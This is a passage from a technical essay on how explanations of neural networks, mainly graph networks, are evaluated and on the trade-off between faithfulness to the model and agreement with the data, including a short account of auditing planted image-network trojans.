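Circuits made of SAE features have the same difficulty, and their faithfulness scores also depend on how many features they include. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports scores from 0.07 to 3.48 for circuits that process ambiguous sentences, where 1 would match the full model. Lowering the threshold for including a feature brought the scores slowly but unevenly closer to 1.

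## How can explanations be tested when no correct answer is known?

Researchers test explanations indirectly, by planting a known pattern in the data, deleting parts of the inputs, retraining the network, resetting its weights or comparing it with a simpler model. Most of these tests measure agreement with either the network or the data, and their results often conflict. For example, some explanation methods for graph networks ranked high when researchers deleted edges from the inputs, but low once the network could adapt to the deletions.

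Most of the tests were developed for instance-level explanations, but the same problems arise for a fragment or a rule that describes a whole class.

### Planted patterns

When no ground truth is available, researchers usually use a synthetic dataset whose labels have a known cause. In BA-Shapes, a standard example, small house-shaped patterns (a square with a triangle on top) are attached to a random graph. The network classifies each node by which part of a house it belongs to, if any. An explanation counts as correct if it identifies the house.

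A network might reach the right labels without following the planted rule, as it might on Lv and Chen's closed-loop dataset. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for graph explanations, and Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer's *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021) both raise this objection. For example, the network that Azzolin and colleagues explained on BAMultiShapes did not follow the planted rule.

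Even the houses are a doubtful ground truth. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that, for several types of node, the square or the triangle alone led to the correct prediction about as reliably as the whole house. An explainer that returned only the triangle might describe the network accurately but still receive a lower score for leaving out the rest. The paper proposes searching for the smallest pattern that produces a particular network's prediction and using that as the ground truth. However, if the search scores patterns in isolation, it relies on the network's response to unusual inputs.

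Some benchmarks are also too easy. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) reports that a trivial baseline that names a random node or edge can recover the ground truth in some existing datasets. The paper provides a generator for harder datasets and reports that eight leading explainers failed when the planted pattern was large. The explainers may be at fault, but the same result would occur if the network needed only part of a large pattern.

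Some evidence supports the use of planted patterns. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* scored explainers on three datasets, first by agreement with the known pattern and then by a combination of sufficiency (the explanation alone preserves the prediction) and necessity (removing it changes the prediction). The two scores were strongly correlated, which suggests that the networks relied on the known patterns and that the second score could replace the first where no pattern is known. A later comparison on more datasets did not find this correlation.

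### Keeping or removing the explained part

That comparison is GInX-Eval, by Amara and colleagues. They began with the standard test, which gives the network only the explanation and checks whether its output stays the same:

faithfulness = 1 − average of |p(G) − p(h(G))|.

Here p(G) is the probability the network gives to the correct class for the whole graph G, and p(h(G)) is the probability for the explanation alone. A related test is to remove the explanation from the graph and check whether the network's output changes a lot.

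Amara and colleagues used two synthetic datasets, three sets of molecules and a set of graphs made from images of handwritten digits. Five of the six had a ground truth. They tested three artificial explainers alongside the real ones. Truth returns the ground truth, Inverse returns everything else, and Random gives every edge a random importance.

Truth had a faithfulness of only about 0.5 on every dataset except Benzene. For a network that gives whole graphs a probability of 0.95, this could mean that the probability falls to 0.45 when the network receives only the supposedly correct explanation. One reason is that the explanations are out-of-distribution inputs. In MUTAG, the ground truth covers only about 4% of the edges on average, so little of the molecule is left. When Amara and colleagues plotted the network's embeddings in two dimensions, the toxic fragments lay closer to non-toxic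 molecules than to toxic ones. Two-dimensional plots distort distances, but the network's predictions for these fragments also support this result.

However, the score would also be 0.5 if the network had never used the ground truth. Amara and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot distinguish the two possibilities.

The artificial explainers produced odder results. Random had the highest faithfulness on one synthetic dataset, and Inverse had by far the highest on the digits. The size of the explanations probably accounts for part of this. *BAGEL* points out that the full input is always a faithful explanation, so researchers also need to report how much of the input an explanation keeps. In the digit graphs, the ground truth covers 23.5% of the edges, so Inverse keeps more than three-quarters of the graph, while the real explainers could keep only ten edges.

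Which explainers rank best also depends on how edges are removed. Amara and colleagues compared deleting edges with setting their weights to zero and keeping all the nodes. The top three explainers differed between the two methods on every dataset except Benzene.

*Zorro* (2021), which presents an explanation method for graph networks, and *BAGEL* use a variant that replaces the features outside the explanation with random values and averages the results. The outcome then doesn't depend on one arbitrary replacement, such as zero, but the variant can still create feature combinations that never occur, as interventional Shapley values can.

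### Retraining on altered data

A network that has trained on inputs with missing parts should no longer find them unfamiliar. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) turned this idea into a test for image networks called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Train a network, and use the explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image by importance.
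2. Overwrite the most important pixels, for instance the top 30%, in both sets of images.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and repeat with other percentages.

The more the accuracy falls, the better the explanation method scores. In the paper, five networks were trained for each method and percentage, because results vary between training runs.

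One objection to ROAR is that it tests a retrained network, not the one that needed explaining. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes that ROAR mainly tests whether a method finds the key features of the dataset. In the two-feature example, if the original model uses only x1 and we remove x1, a retrained model can use x2 instead without losing accuracy. The correct explanation "the model uses x1" therefore gets the worst possible result, the same as an explanation that names an irrelevant feature. The ROAR paper recognises this problem and notes that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is removed.

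ROAR therefore measures whether the removed features contain information about the labels that the remaining ones lack. This is closer to data-awareness than to faithfulness.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, proved that an explanation can get a better ROAR score by losing all its information about the model. In their example, X1 and X2 are independent coin flips and the correct label is X1. Half of the models or explainers point to X1 and the other half to X2. If we remove whichever feature the explanation names, the best possible retrained classifier is right 75% of the time. If we replace every explanation with one that always names X1, accuracy falls to 50%. This counts as an improvement under ROAR, although the new explanation is the same for every model.

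Something similar happens with real images. Song and colleagues compared two ways of removing pixels at random from photographs of birds. With half of the pixels gone, accuracy was 71% when they removed scattered pixels but 28% when they removed a single rectangle, even though neither method used any information about a network. Scattered gaps are easy to fill in from neighbouring pixels, whereas a rectangle can hide a whole bird.

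They then blurred the importance maps from several explanation methods before running ROAR. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network, but it makes the removed areas more compact. One kind of blurring lowered the retrained network's accuracy in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another did so in 74. ROAD, a revised benchmark, had the same weakness, with corresponding counts of 78 and 76. Many of the differences were small, and the 81 comparisons are not independent because they share datasets and methods. Still, a method can clearly lead in ROAR without describing the network better.

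GInX-Eval changes the network less. Instead of training a new one, Amara and colleagues delete the top fraction t of the explanation's edges from all graphs, fine-tune the original network on the reduced training graphs, and calculate

GInX(t) = 1 − test accuracy.

They also ask whether an explainer puts the most important edges first:

EdgeRank = Σ (1 − t) · [GInX(t + 0.1) − GInX(t)],

where t runs from 0 to 0.8 in steps of 0.1. If removing the first tenth of the edges lowers accuracy by 0.3 and nothing changes afterwards, EdgeRank is 0.30. If the same fall occurs only at the last step, it is 0.06.

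On a synthetic dataset of houses and grids, GInX-Eval worked as intended. Accuracy fell sharply once 10% of the edges were removed with Truth, fell later with Random, and did not fall with Inverse. Without fine-tuning, accuracy fell for all three, so part of that drop came from unfamiliar inputs.

The results on the other datasets are harder to interpret because, except on Benzene, removing random edges lowered accuracy about as much as removing the ground-truth edges. On MUTAG, the fine-tuned network still reached 85% accuracy with half of the edges in the graphs removed at random. Amara and colleagues attribute this to correlated edges, the same redundancy problem as in ROAR.

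The paper also reports that five methods, including Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, removed edges that were less informative than those Random removed, and concludes that these methods are no better than guessing. The evidence for that conclusion is weak because the test can barely distinguish the ground truth from random edges. Deleting random edges damages every part of a graph, whereas deleting the edges in a good explanation may remove one pattern and leave a redundant one in place. The paper also contradicts itself by later describing two of the five methods, RCExplainer and PGExplainer, as performing well on GInX.

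### Training a network to follow the explanation

Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, train a new network to rely on the explained part instead of removing that part before retraining. They argue that if the explanation identifies what causes the label, the new network should cope better with unfamiliar graphs.

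For each explainer, they find the connected fragment that its explanations most often share and mark every node that belongs to a copy of it. They then train a network to minimise

cross-entropy + λ · Σ g²,

where the sum covers the unmarked nodes and g measures how strongly the network's output responds to a change in a node. The penalty pushes the network to ignore everything outside the explanation. Its Explanation-Generalization Score (EGS) is the percentage by which it beats an ordinary network on shifted data:

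EGS = 100 · (guided accuracy − ordinary accuracy) / ordinary accuracy.

An improvement from 0.70 to 0.77, for example, gives an EGS of 10.

The experiment used two synthetic datasets, in which the class depends on triangles or pentagons, and two sets of molecules. One of the molecule sets is called MUTAG but has 4,592 molecules, so it is not the 188-molecule dataset of the same name. Zhang and colleagues divided each dataset into four parts by a property such as molecular weight, trained on one part and tested on the other three. With eight explainers, four kinds of graph network and repeated runs, this required 11,200 trained models.

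Guidance from the ground truth improved all 32 results the paper lists for one kind of network, by between 0.01% and 10.58%. These gains are probably too high, because each is the best of three results, one from each of the other parts of the data. If guidance had no effect and the three results varied independently around zero, the best would still be positive seven times out of eight. All 32 would then be positive only about 1% of the time, so the benefit is unlikely to be pure chance. Another kind of network did worse with guidance on two parts of one molecular dataset.

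On the larger mutagen dataset, most explainers scored above zero but well below the ground truth. On the triangle dataset, many scored exactly zero because their most common fragment was a path of three nodes. This path occurs almost everywhere, so every node counted as important and the penalty had nothing to act on. A score of zero on this dataset is therefore weak evidence about the original explanations.

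A more basic limitation is that EGS doesn't test faithfulness. Suppose it is applied to the network that learned colour instead of shape from Khanzadeh and colleagues' digits. A faithful explanation would name colour, and a new network trained to rely on colour would fail when the colours changed. The faithful explanation would therefore score low, while an unfaithful one that named shape would score high. Zhang and colleagues may intend this, since they want explanations that identify real causes, such as the part of a molecule that makes it an antibiotic, but someone looking for errors in the original network would need a different test.

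### Resetting the network's weights

If an explanation describes what a network learned, it should change when the network loses what it learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) tests this for image explanations by replacing the trained weights with random ones, all at once, layer after layer, or in a single layer while the others stay fixed. For the linear model w1·x1 + w2·x2, the gradient is (w1, w2), so changing the weights changes a gradient explanation.

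A companion test trains a second network on the same images with shuffled labels. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, did not depend on either the weights or the training data, although they had performed well on other measures.

Some explainers for graph networks have a similar problem. In *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022) saved copies of a network at different stages of training and compared the explanations with each copy's accuracy. PGExplainer and one version of GNNExplainer seemed to find the relevant edges even when the network performed badly. A planted-pattern benchmark would give them high scores for this, though a network that cannot do the task has probably not learned the pattern.

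Passing the test is only weak evidence that a method is correct. For the linear model, a faulty method that always reported the weights in the wrong order, as (w2, w1), would pass because its output would change with every reset, but it would still be wrong about which feature matters more.

Failing the test is not always conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result depends on the task. It used images containing two objects, such as a digit and a geometric shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided Backpropagation now passed, because it highlighted the right object for each network and produced a clearly different map for a random one. In a picture of a single object, maps for a trained and a random network may look alike because both follow the object's outline.

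The test is still useful as a first check because it takes little compute and needs no ground truth. It could also help test generated explanations, since anything that comes from the generator's prior should also appear for a random network. The descriptions of language-model features that scored well on random networks failed such a check.

### Fidelity of a simpler model

Researchers measure fidelity by fitting a simpler model to a network's outputs, in addition to using grounded rules and human prediction tests with DAG-Explainer or generated images.

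Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, examines what high fidelity implies. He fits a straight-line formula g to the outputs of a network f and defines the linearity score

λ(f) = 1 − (mean squared difference between f and g) / (variance of f).

A score of 1 means the formula reproduces the network exactly. Replacing f with the true values in the same calculation gives R², a common measure of accuracy.

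| Data | λ(f) | R², network | R², linear model of the data | R², linear copy of the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic curve | −0.01 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Medical insurance costs | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

The score behaves sensibly on the synthetic curve, x·sin(x), which no straight line fits. On the insurance data, the linear copy reproduces 92% of the variance in the network's outputs, but it predicts actual costs less well than a linear model trained directly on the data. Eshbaugh concludes that a copy can agree with a network without capturing the signal in the data. The remaining 8% of the variance seems to include what made the network better than a linear model.

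This gap is surprisingly large, however. If all the fits used the same cases, the copy could do worse than the direct linear model only to the extent that the network's own errors follow a linear pattern. The gap is 0.11 and the network's total error is only 0.13, so a linear correction would remove most of that error. Well-trained networks don't usually have errors that are so easy to correct. The way the models were fitted or tested may explain part of the gap.

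This doesn't weaken the general conclusion, which also follows from the definition of fidelity. It matters in practice because no substitute is perfect. To explain a language model that grades student writing, *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) copies its grades with simpler models. The copies reproduced 81% to 95% of the variance in the grades, and the paper interprets only that part. This is sensible, but the remaining 5% to 19% may come from the unfair or mistaken grades that most need explaining.

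Eshbaugh's third experiment used California house prices. He trained a network on districts in the middle 80% by income, then tested it on the poorest and richest 10%. The linearity score was about 0.65 in the middle and at the top, but only 0.29 at the bottom. The copy was less accurate than the network in the middle range and more accurate at the top, even though its fidelity was nearly the same in both, so the network's unreliability at the top could not be detected from fidelity.

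### Faithfulness depends on the test inputs

As with house prices, an explanation's score can depend on the data used to test it. Dasgupta and colleagues define the sufficiency of an explanation as the chance that another input to which it applies gets the same prediction. Suppose a network labels a photograph "savannah", and the explanation is that the photograph contains a zebra. If the network gives that label to 95 of 100 zebra photographs from a nature reserve, the explanation's sufficiency there is 0.95. If the same network gives the label to only 30 of 100 zebra photographs taken by people in a city, most of them at the zoo, the same explanation has a sufficiency of 0.30.

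Estimating measures such as sufficiency takes many examples if explanations rarely repeat, so short rules, which are easier to read, are also easier to verify. Dasgupta and colleagues used decision trees as their own explanations, so the true sufficiency was 1. With 2,048 possible explanations, the estimate took 4,300 examples to reach 0.9. When explanations highlighted every word of a film review, no two reviews had the same explanation, and the estimate was 0 although the true value was again 1.

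The choice of inputs can also reverse a comparison between methods. Wang and colleagues measure an explanation's error in predicting how a graph network's output changes when the graph changes slightly. On the Cora citation network, a simple gradient method had an error of 0.0007 when they changed the edge weights by up to 0.5, compared with 0.09 for a version of GNNExplainer. When they randomly dropped edges instead, the gradient method's error was 0.38 and GNNExplainer's was 0.11. Their own method, KEC, did best in both cases, but they designed it to minimise this error.

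Different questions about the same inputs can produce the same kind of reversal. Suppose a molecule has two NO2 groups and one NH2 group. The network adds 0.6 to a molecule's score if it has at least one NO2 group and 0.4 if it has an NH2 group, so this molecule scores 1. One explanation is a single NO2 group, and another is the NH2 group.

- If we keep only the explained group, the NO2 group scores 0.6 and the NH2 group 0.4, so the first explanation seems more faithful.
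- If we remove the explained group, the score stays at 1 without the NO2 group, because the other one is still there, but falls to 0.6 without the NH2 group. Now the second explanation seems more faithful.

Neither test is mistaken. One asks what is enough for a high score, and the other asks what the score depends on.

### Choosing a measure by its use

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that such conflicts are to be expected, because "faithful" leaves open what an explanation claims. They rewrite eight existing measures in a common form with three parts:

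- the comparisons, which are the altered inputs that the test uses;
- the assessment, which says what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour;
- the aggregation, which combines the assessments into one number, usually by averaging.

In the test that keeps only the explained group, the comparison is that group alone, and the assessment is how much of the score it retains. Other measures make many random changes and check whether the explanation predicts how each one affects the score. Shanklin and colleagues propose that whoever runs a test should justify each part of it by what the explanation is for, which rules govern the explanation and what those rules are for, rather than look for one correct measure.

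Shanklin and colleagues use the example of the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. The notice must state the principal reasons for the refusal, and official guidance says these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile, using Shapley values to divide the difference in score among the factors, and naming the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues find that the legal setting supports some of the choices in this procedure but leaves others open.

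The guidance does not fix the comparison group. One of its two example methods compares the applicant with people at or just above the passing score, and the other with all applicants. Suppose an applicant has 40 points for income and 30 for credit history. If the averages are 50 and 35 near the passing score and 45 and 45 for all applicants, the first method gives income as the main reason for the refusal and the second gives credit history.

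The proposal makes such choices visible and open to challenge, which is better than reporting a single "faithfulness" score. It is less useful to a developer exploring a network without a fixed purpose or a legal rule. It also covers only instance-level explanations that rank or select features, and it leaves out tests that change the model, such as ROAR. For model-level explanations, the table lists what each kind of test can contribute.

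| Test | Inputs used | Criterion measured | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted pattern | Synthetic data with a known cause | Truth about the data | The network may have learned something else |
| Keeping or removing the explained part | Fragments, or inputs with parts missing | Faithfulness | The altered inputs are out-of-distribution |
| Retraining (ROAR) or fine-tuning (GInX-Eval) | Training and test data with parts missing | Mostly data-awareness | The tested network is not the original, and redundant features hide each other |
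| Explanation-guided training (EGS) | Data from a different range than the training data | Truth about causes in the data | A faithful explanation of a shortcut gets a low score |
| Weight reset | Ordinary inputs to an altered network | Whether the explanation depends on the network at all | A wrong explanation can also change with the weights |
| Fidelity of a simpler model | Any stated set, usually real data | Faithfulness of outputs | The result holds only for that set and can miss rare but important behaviour |

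## When the criteria conflict, which should give way?

Which criterion should give way depends on what the explanation is for. Someone looking for hidden faults in a network may need an explanation that resembles nothing in the data, but such an explanation is of little use for learning about the world. No formula for combining the two criteria avoids this choice, because different formulas select different explanations, even when there are only three candidates.

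### Four ways to choose among three fragments

Suppose a search finds three fragments for a class. K has a score faithfulness of 1.0 and a self-support of 0.2, L has 0.6 and 0.55, and M has 0.2 and 1.0. None is worse than another on both counts, so all three are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative is at least as good on every measure and better on one. As *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) points out, there is no best Pareto-optimal solution without some further criterion. Four rules are available:

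- Admit only explanations found in the data, then take the most faithful. All three fragments occur in the data, so this rule selects K.
- Add the two measures with weights. This selects K or M, depending on the weights, but never L.
- Require a minimum on each measure. A minimum of 0.5 leaves only L.
- Report both measures and let the user choose. The user sees all three.

To see why no weighted sum selects L, let w be the weight on faithfulness and 1 − w the weight on self-support. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so this covers every possible pair.

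| Fragment | w = 0.25 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K (1.0, 0.2) | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| L (0.6, 0.55) | 0.56 | 0.575 | 0.59 |
| M (0.2, 1.0) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

K and M tie at 0.6 when the weights are equal, and any other weights raise one of them above 0.6. L's total is 0.55 + 0.05·w, which never exceeds 0.6, so L never wins. On a plot of the two measures, L lies just below the straight line from K to M. *ParetoChat* (2026) notes that weighted sums can miss such points when the options are discrete, and *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) warns that weighted sums tend to select extreme solutions. If L's self-support were 0.65, L would win, but only for w between about 0.47 and 0.53.

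Weighted sums work better when explanations can change gradually, which is not possible when choosing between fragments of a molecule. According to *Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum* (2022), they can reach every Pareto-optimal solution of a convex problem. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues, 2024) lets users set the weights for instance-level feature attributions. The main version combines faithfulness with robustness (similar inputs get similar explanations) and smoothness (similar features get similar credit). Each property has a convex loss made of squared differences, so changing the weights moves the explanation smoothly between trade-offs.

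For fragments, a limit is more flexible than a weight. *Pseudoconvex Problems in Operational Decision Systems* (2026) describes a method that optimises one measure and sets limits on the others. If we maximise faithfulness and require a self-support of at least 0.2, we get K. Raising the limit to 0.5 gives L, and 0.6 gives M. This method can take more computing than a weighted sum, but not noticeably more if the fragments are already scored.

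The limit is hard to choose. A minimum of 0.7 on both measures would leave no explanations, while 0.5 may be too low. On MUTAG, about 66% of the molecules are mutagenic, so a fragment with a self-support of 0.55 for that class would occur at a higher rate among the non-mutagenic molecules. L would then be a poor explanation, and little would be lost if a weighted sum missed it. A sensible minimum for self-support has to be higher than the class's share of the dataset.

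Filtering by occurrence has the opposite weakness, because it is easy to pass. K passes even though the network assigns four-fifths of the graphs that contain it to another class. A similar problem arises with counterfactuals, which are altered inputs that change a model's output. *P²CE* (2026) accepts only counterfactuals within the data distribution and then returns the Pareto-optimal ones. But *CountARFactuals* (2024) shows that an earlier method's measure of plausibility can rate a counterfactual as realistic even where data are sparse. DAG-Explainer combines a filter with weights, so it can have both weaknesses.

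Reporting every Pareto-optimal explanation avoids a hidden choice between criteria, but the list may be long. In *Interpreting Graph Inference with Skyline Explanations*, Qiu, Che and colleagues (2025) explain a single prediction of a graph network with a Pareto-optimal set of subgraphs. They concede that the full set can be too large to inspect, so they cap its size, which requires choosing which subgraphs to keep. Their main example uses three measures: how much the prediction changes without the subgraph, how well the subgraph alone preserves it, and how small the subgraph is. None of these concerns the training data, though self-support could be added as a fourth.

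### Looking for faults

Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish two reasons for analysing a model. An auditor wants to learn about the model, and a scientist wants to learn about the world through it. Freiesleben and colleagues say the two goals "must not be conflated" and note that an auditor may care how a model behaves on unrealistic combinations of features.

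In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested methods for this kind of audit by planting 12 faults, called trojans, in an image network. Each trojan made the network give a particular wrong answer when the image contained a trigger. For example, adding a small smiley emoji to a photograph made the network answer "bullfrog" 96% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so a normal test would probably not have raised suspicion.

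An explanation drawn from photographs without the emoji cannot reveal this trojan. Casper and colleagues therefore tested methods that generate triggers from scratch, and judged them by whether they helped people identify the real ones. They report that these methods did better than feature attribution but still had much room for improvement. Most of the 16 attribution methods struggled to beat a simple edge detector at locating a trigger, even in images that contained it. But the two groups of methods had different tasks, so the results don't measure how large the advantage is.

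Casper and colleagues had planted the triggers by further training the model on altered images, and 1 image in 3,000 contained the emoji. "An emoji means bullfrog" is a data-aware explanation for that altered training set, since the emoji occurs there and almost always goes with that label. But an auditor may not have the altered images, and even one who did would miss the pattern if they required it to occur in at least 1% of them, as Lv and Chen did on MUTAG. An auditor should therefore not filter explanations by how often their patterns occur in the data.

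Realism can still help an auditor understand what a search finds. One of Casper and colleagues' own methods pastes natural features into photographs where they don't belong, and these features are easy to recognise.

### Learning about the world from a model

A scientist needs realistic inputs and a model that fits them well. Freiesleben and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary researcher, Laura, who uses real data from Portuguese schools to study how pupils' mathematics grades vary with their Portuguese grades. She trains a neural network to predict the mathematics grade from all the recorded attributes. Its mean squared error is 8.9, compared with 16.0 for a straight line based only on the Portuguese grade.

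To answer her question, Laura averages the network's predictions over pupils who have a given Portuguese grade:

g(x) = E[m(X) | X_p = x],

where m is the network, X is a pupil's attributes and X_p is the Portuguese grade. This is the observational value function from Shapley values, with one known feature. The interventional version would include pupils unlike any in the school data.

The answer is fairly precise for grades between 8 and 17 out of 20, but the confidence intervals are wide outside that range, where there are few pupils. Most of the uncertainty comes from the network, not from the averaging, so a more faithful description of this network would not have helped much. For Laura, a peculiarity of one network is an error, although an auditor would be looking for it. The gene experiment by Chen and colleagues also favoured credits that followed the data.

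Laura could also have averaged the pupils' actual mathematics grades. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend using a model mainly when inputs are easy to collect but outcomes are not, since the model can fill gaps between the known cases. They also caution that the result is only an association, so Laura could not use it to learn whether tutoring in Portuguese improves mathematics.

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that an accurate model and a faithful explanation cannot establish how a phenomenon works, however good both are. They begin with networks that detected a viral respiratory infection in chest X-rays. Explanations correctly showed that the networks relied partly on the markers labeling the left or right side of an image. Swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the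 output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, so the markers predicted the diagnosis despite having nothing to do with the disease.

An explanation that named the markers would probably meet both criteria, because the networks used the markers, which helped to separate the classes in the training data. At new hospitals, where the markers no longer coincided with the classes, the networks lost about half their performance.

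Testing at more hospitals does not always expose such a feature. Oh and Jin give the example of patient positioning during imaging, which was consistently related to the diagnosis in both of the study's datasets. If that relationship holds everywhere researchers can test, a network that relies on positioning and one that relies on signs of disease would give the same answers on every available image. To tell the two networks apart, researchers would have to edit an image or find a ward that positions all patients identically, and both require knowledge from outside the model.

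The argument holds even without misleading features. Two models can match a phenomenon on every possible input and still compute the answer differently, so at most one works as the phenomenon does. Oh and Jin conclude that no rule combining accuracy and faithfulness, "however weighted or thresholded", can identify the right one. They do not discuss data-awareness, but adding it would not help, because it only counts which patterns occur and which class they get.

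One reply is that researchers could restrict the model in advance to mechanisms they consider possible. A faithful explanation might then describe the real mechanism, but only because the researchers had assumed part of it, so the explanation would still be a hypothesis to test. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) is more optimistic. It compares explanations to idealised scientific models, which can give insight despite their simplifications. But it also calls for researchers to know where an explanation departs from the truth and to validate it, so the two positions are close in practice.

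### Expert review and changed conditions

Experts can judge an explanation more easily if it resembles cases they know. In Qiu and colleagues' example, a network has labelled a Bitcoin address as illicit, and investigators want to compare the reason with known forms of money laundering. A peel chain moves a large sum through a series of transactions and splits off a small amount each time. A spindle sends small amounts through many addresses along long paths to one destination. The three explanatory subgraphs in the example match a peel chain, a spindle and a combination of the two. A subgraph that matched no real transaction pattern would give the investigators little to check.

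Familiarity can also mislead. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may deceive people about how a model works. Faithfulness tests should therefore come before experts see the explanations. Experts should also see unfamiliar patterns, because a new laundering scheme would not match any familiar one and might be the network's most valuable finding.

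When the network's inputs change after training, the training data become the wrong reference for data-awareness. A pattern in 0.5% of the training graphs would fail a 1% threshold, even if it occurred in 20% of the graphs the network now receives. It would be better to count occurrences in the new graphs. This doesn't require correct labels, because support and denial use the network's own answers.

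For the same reason, the recount would not show that the network had become less accurate. If the X-ray networks kept following the markers at a new hospital, the markers' self-support would stay high while the networks' diagnoses got worse. Detecting that decline requires correct diagnoses from the new hospital. New inputs are also only a sample of what will come later, and Casper and colleagues note that many failures in use come from features nobody anticipated.

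### Should faithfulness always come first?

The case for giving faithfulness strict priority is that an explanation of a model has to be true of the model. Agreement with the data cannot correct a false explanation and may make it more convincing, as in fairwashing. Someone who only wants to know about the data can often analyse the data directly. Chen and colleagues consider faithfulness to the model the best choice for most uses of explainable AI, because the aim is usually to explain the model itself. Tadesse and colleagues cite research in which people auditing models for compliance did better with faithful explanations, even complex ones.

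Giving faithfulness strict priority is convincing as a way to rule out false explanations, but not as a way to rank true ones. Under strict priority, the smallest difference in faithfulness outweighs any difference in data-awareness. A fragment with a score of 1.0 and a self-support of 0.2 would beat one with a score of 0.999 and a self-support of 1.0. If score faithfulness decided the ranking, XGNN's impossible molecule, which scores 1.0, would also beat any real fragment that scored slightly less.

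People who object to that molecule are often objecting to a further claim, that it is typical of what the network classifies as mutagenic. That claim is false, so we would also reject it if faithfulness always took priority. Tadesse and colleagues' evidence also varies by task. Robustness mattered more than faithfulness when people had to predict how a model would behave in new cases.

### Should an explanation have to meet both?

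Requiring both criteria prevents a high value on one from hiding a failure on the other. K's perfect score makes up for its low self-support in a weighted sum, but not under a minimum. Lv and Chen give a further reason to require discrimination between classes. A model-level explanation should show how the network tells the classes apart, and it can't if the network often assigns graphs containing the explanation to another class. A reason to require occurrence is that a network's response to unfamiliar inputs may be an accident of training that never affects a real decision.

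This argument is sound for a summary of how a network handles ordinary cases, but not for an audit, because an accident of training can become a real fault when somebody supplies the unusual input that triggers it. If an auditor had only ordinary photographs, a strict requirement would remove the emoji trojan from the results.

A minimum on score faithfulness can exclude a good explanation even in ordinary cases. M has perfect self-support, and its score may be low only because it was scored as an isolated fragment. When no explanation passes both minimums, showing the near misses with their two values would therefore be more useful than returning an empty list.
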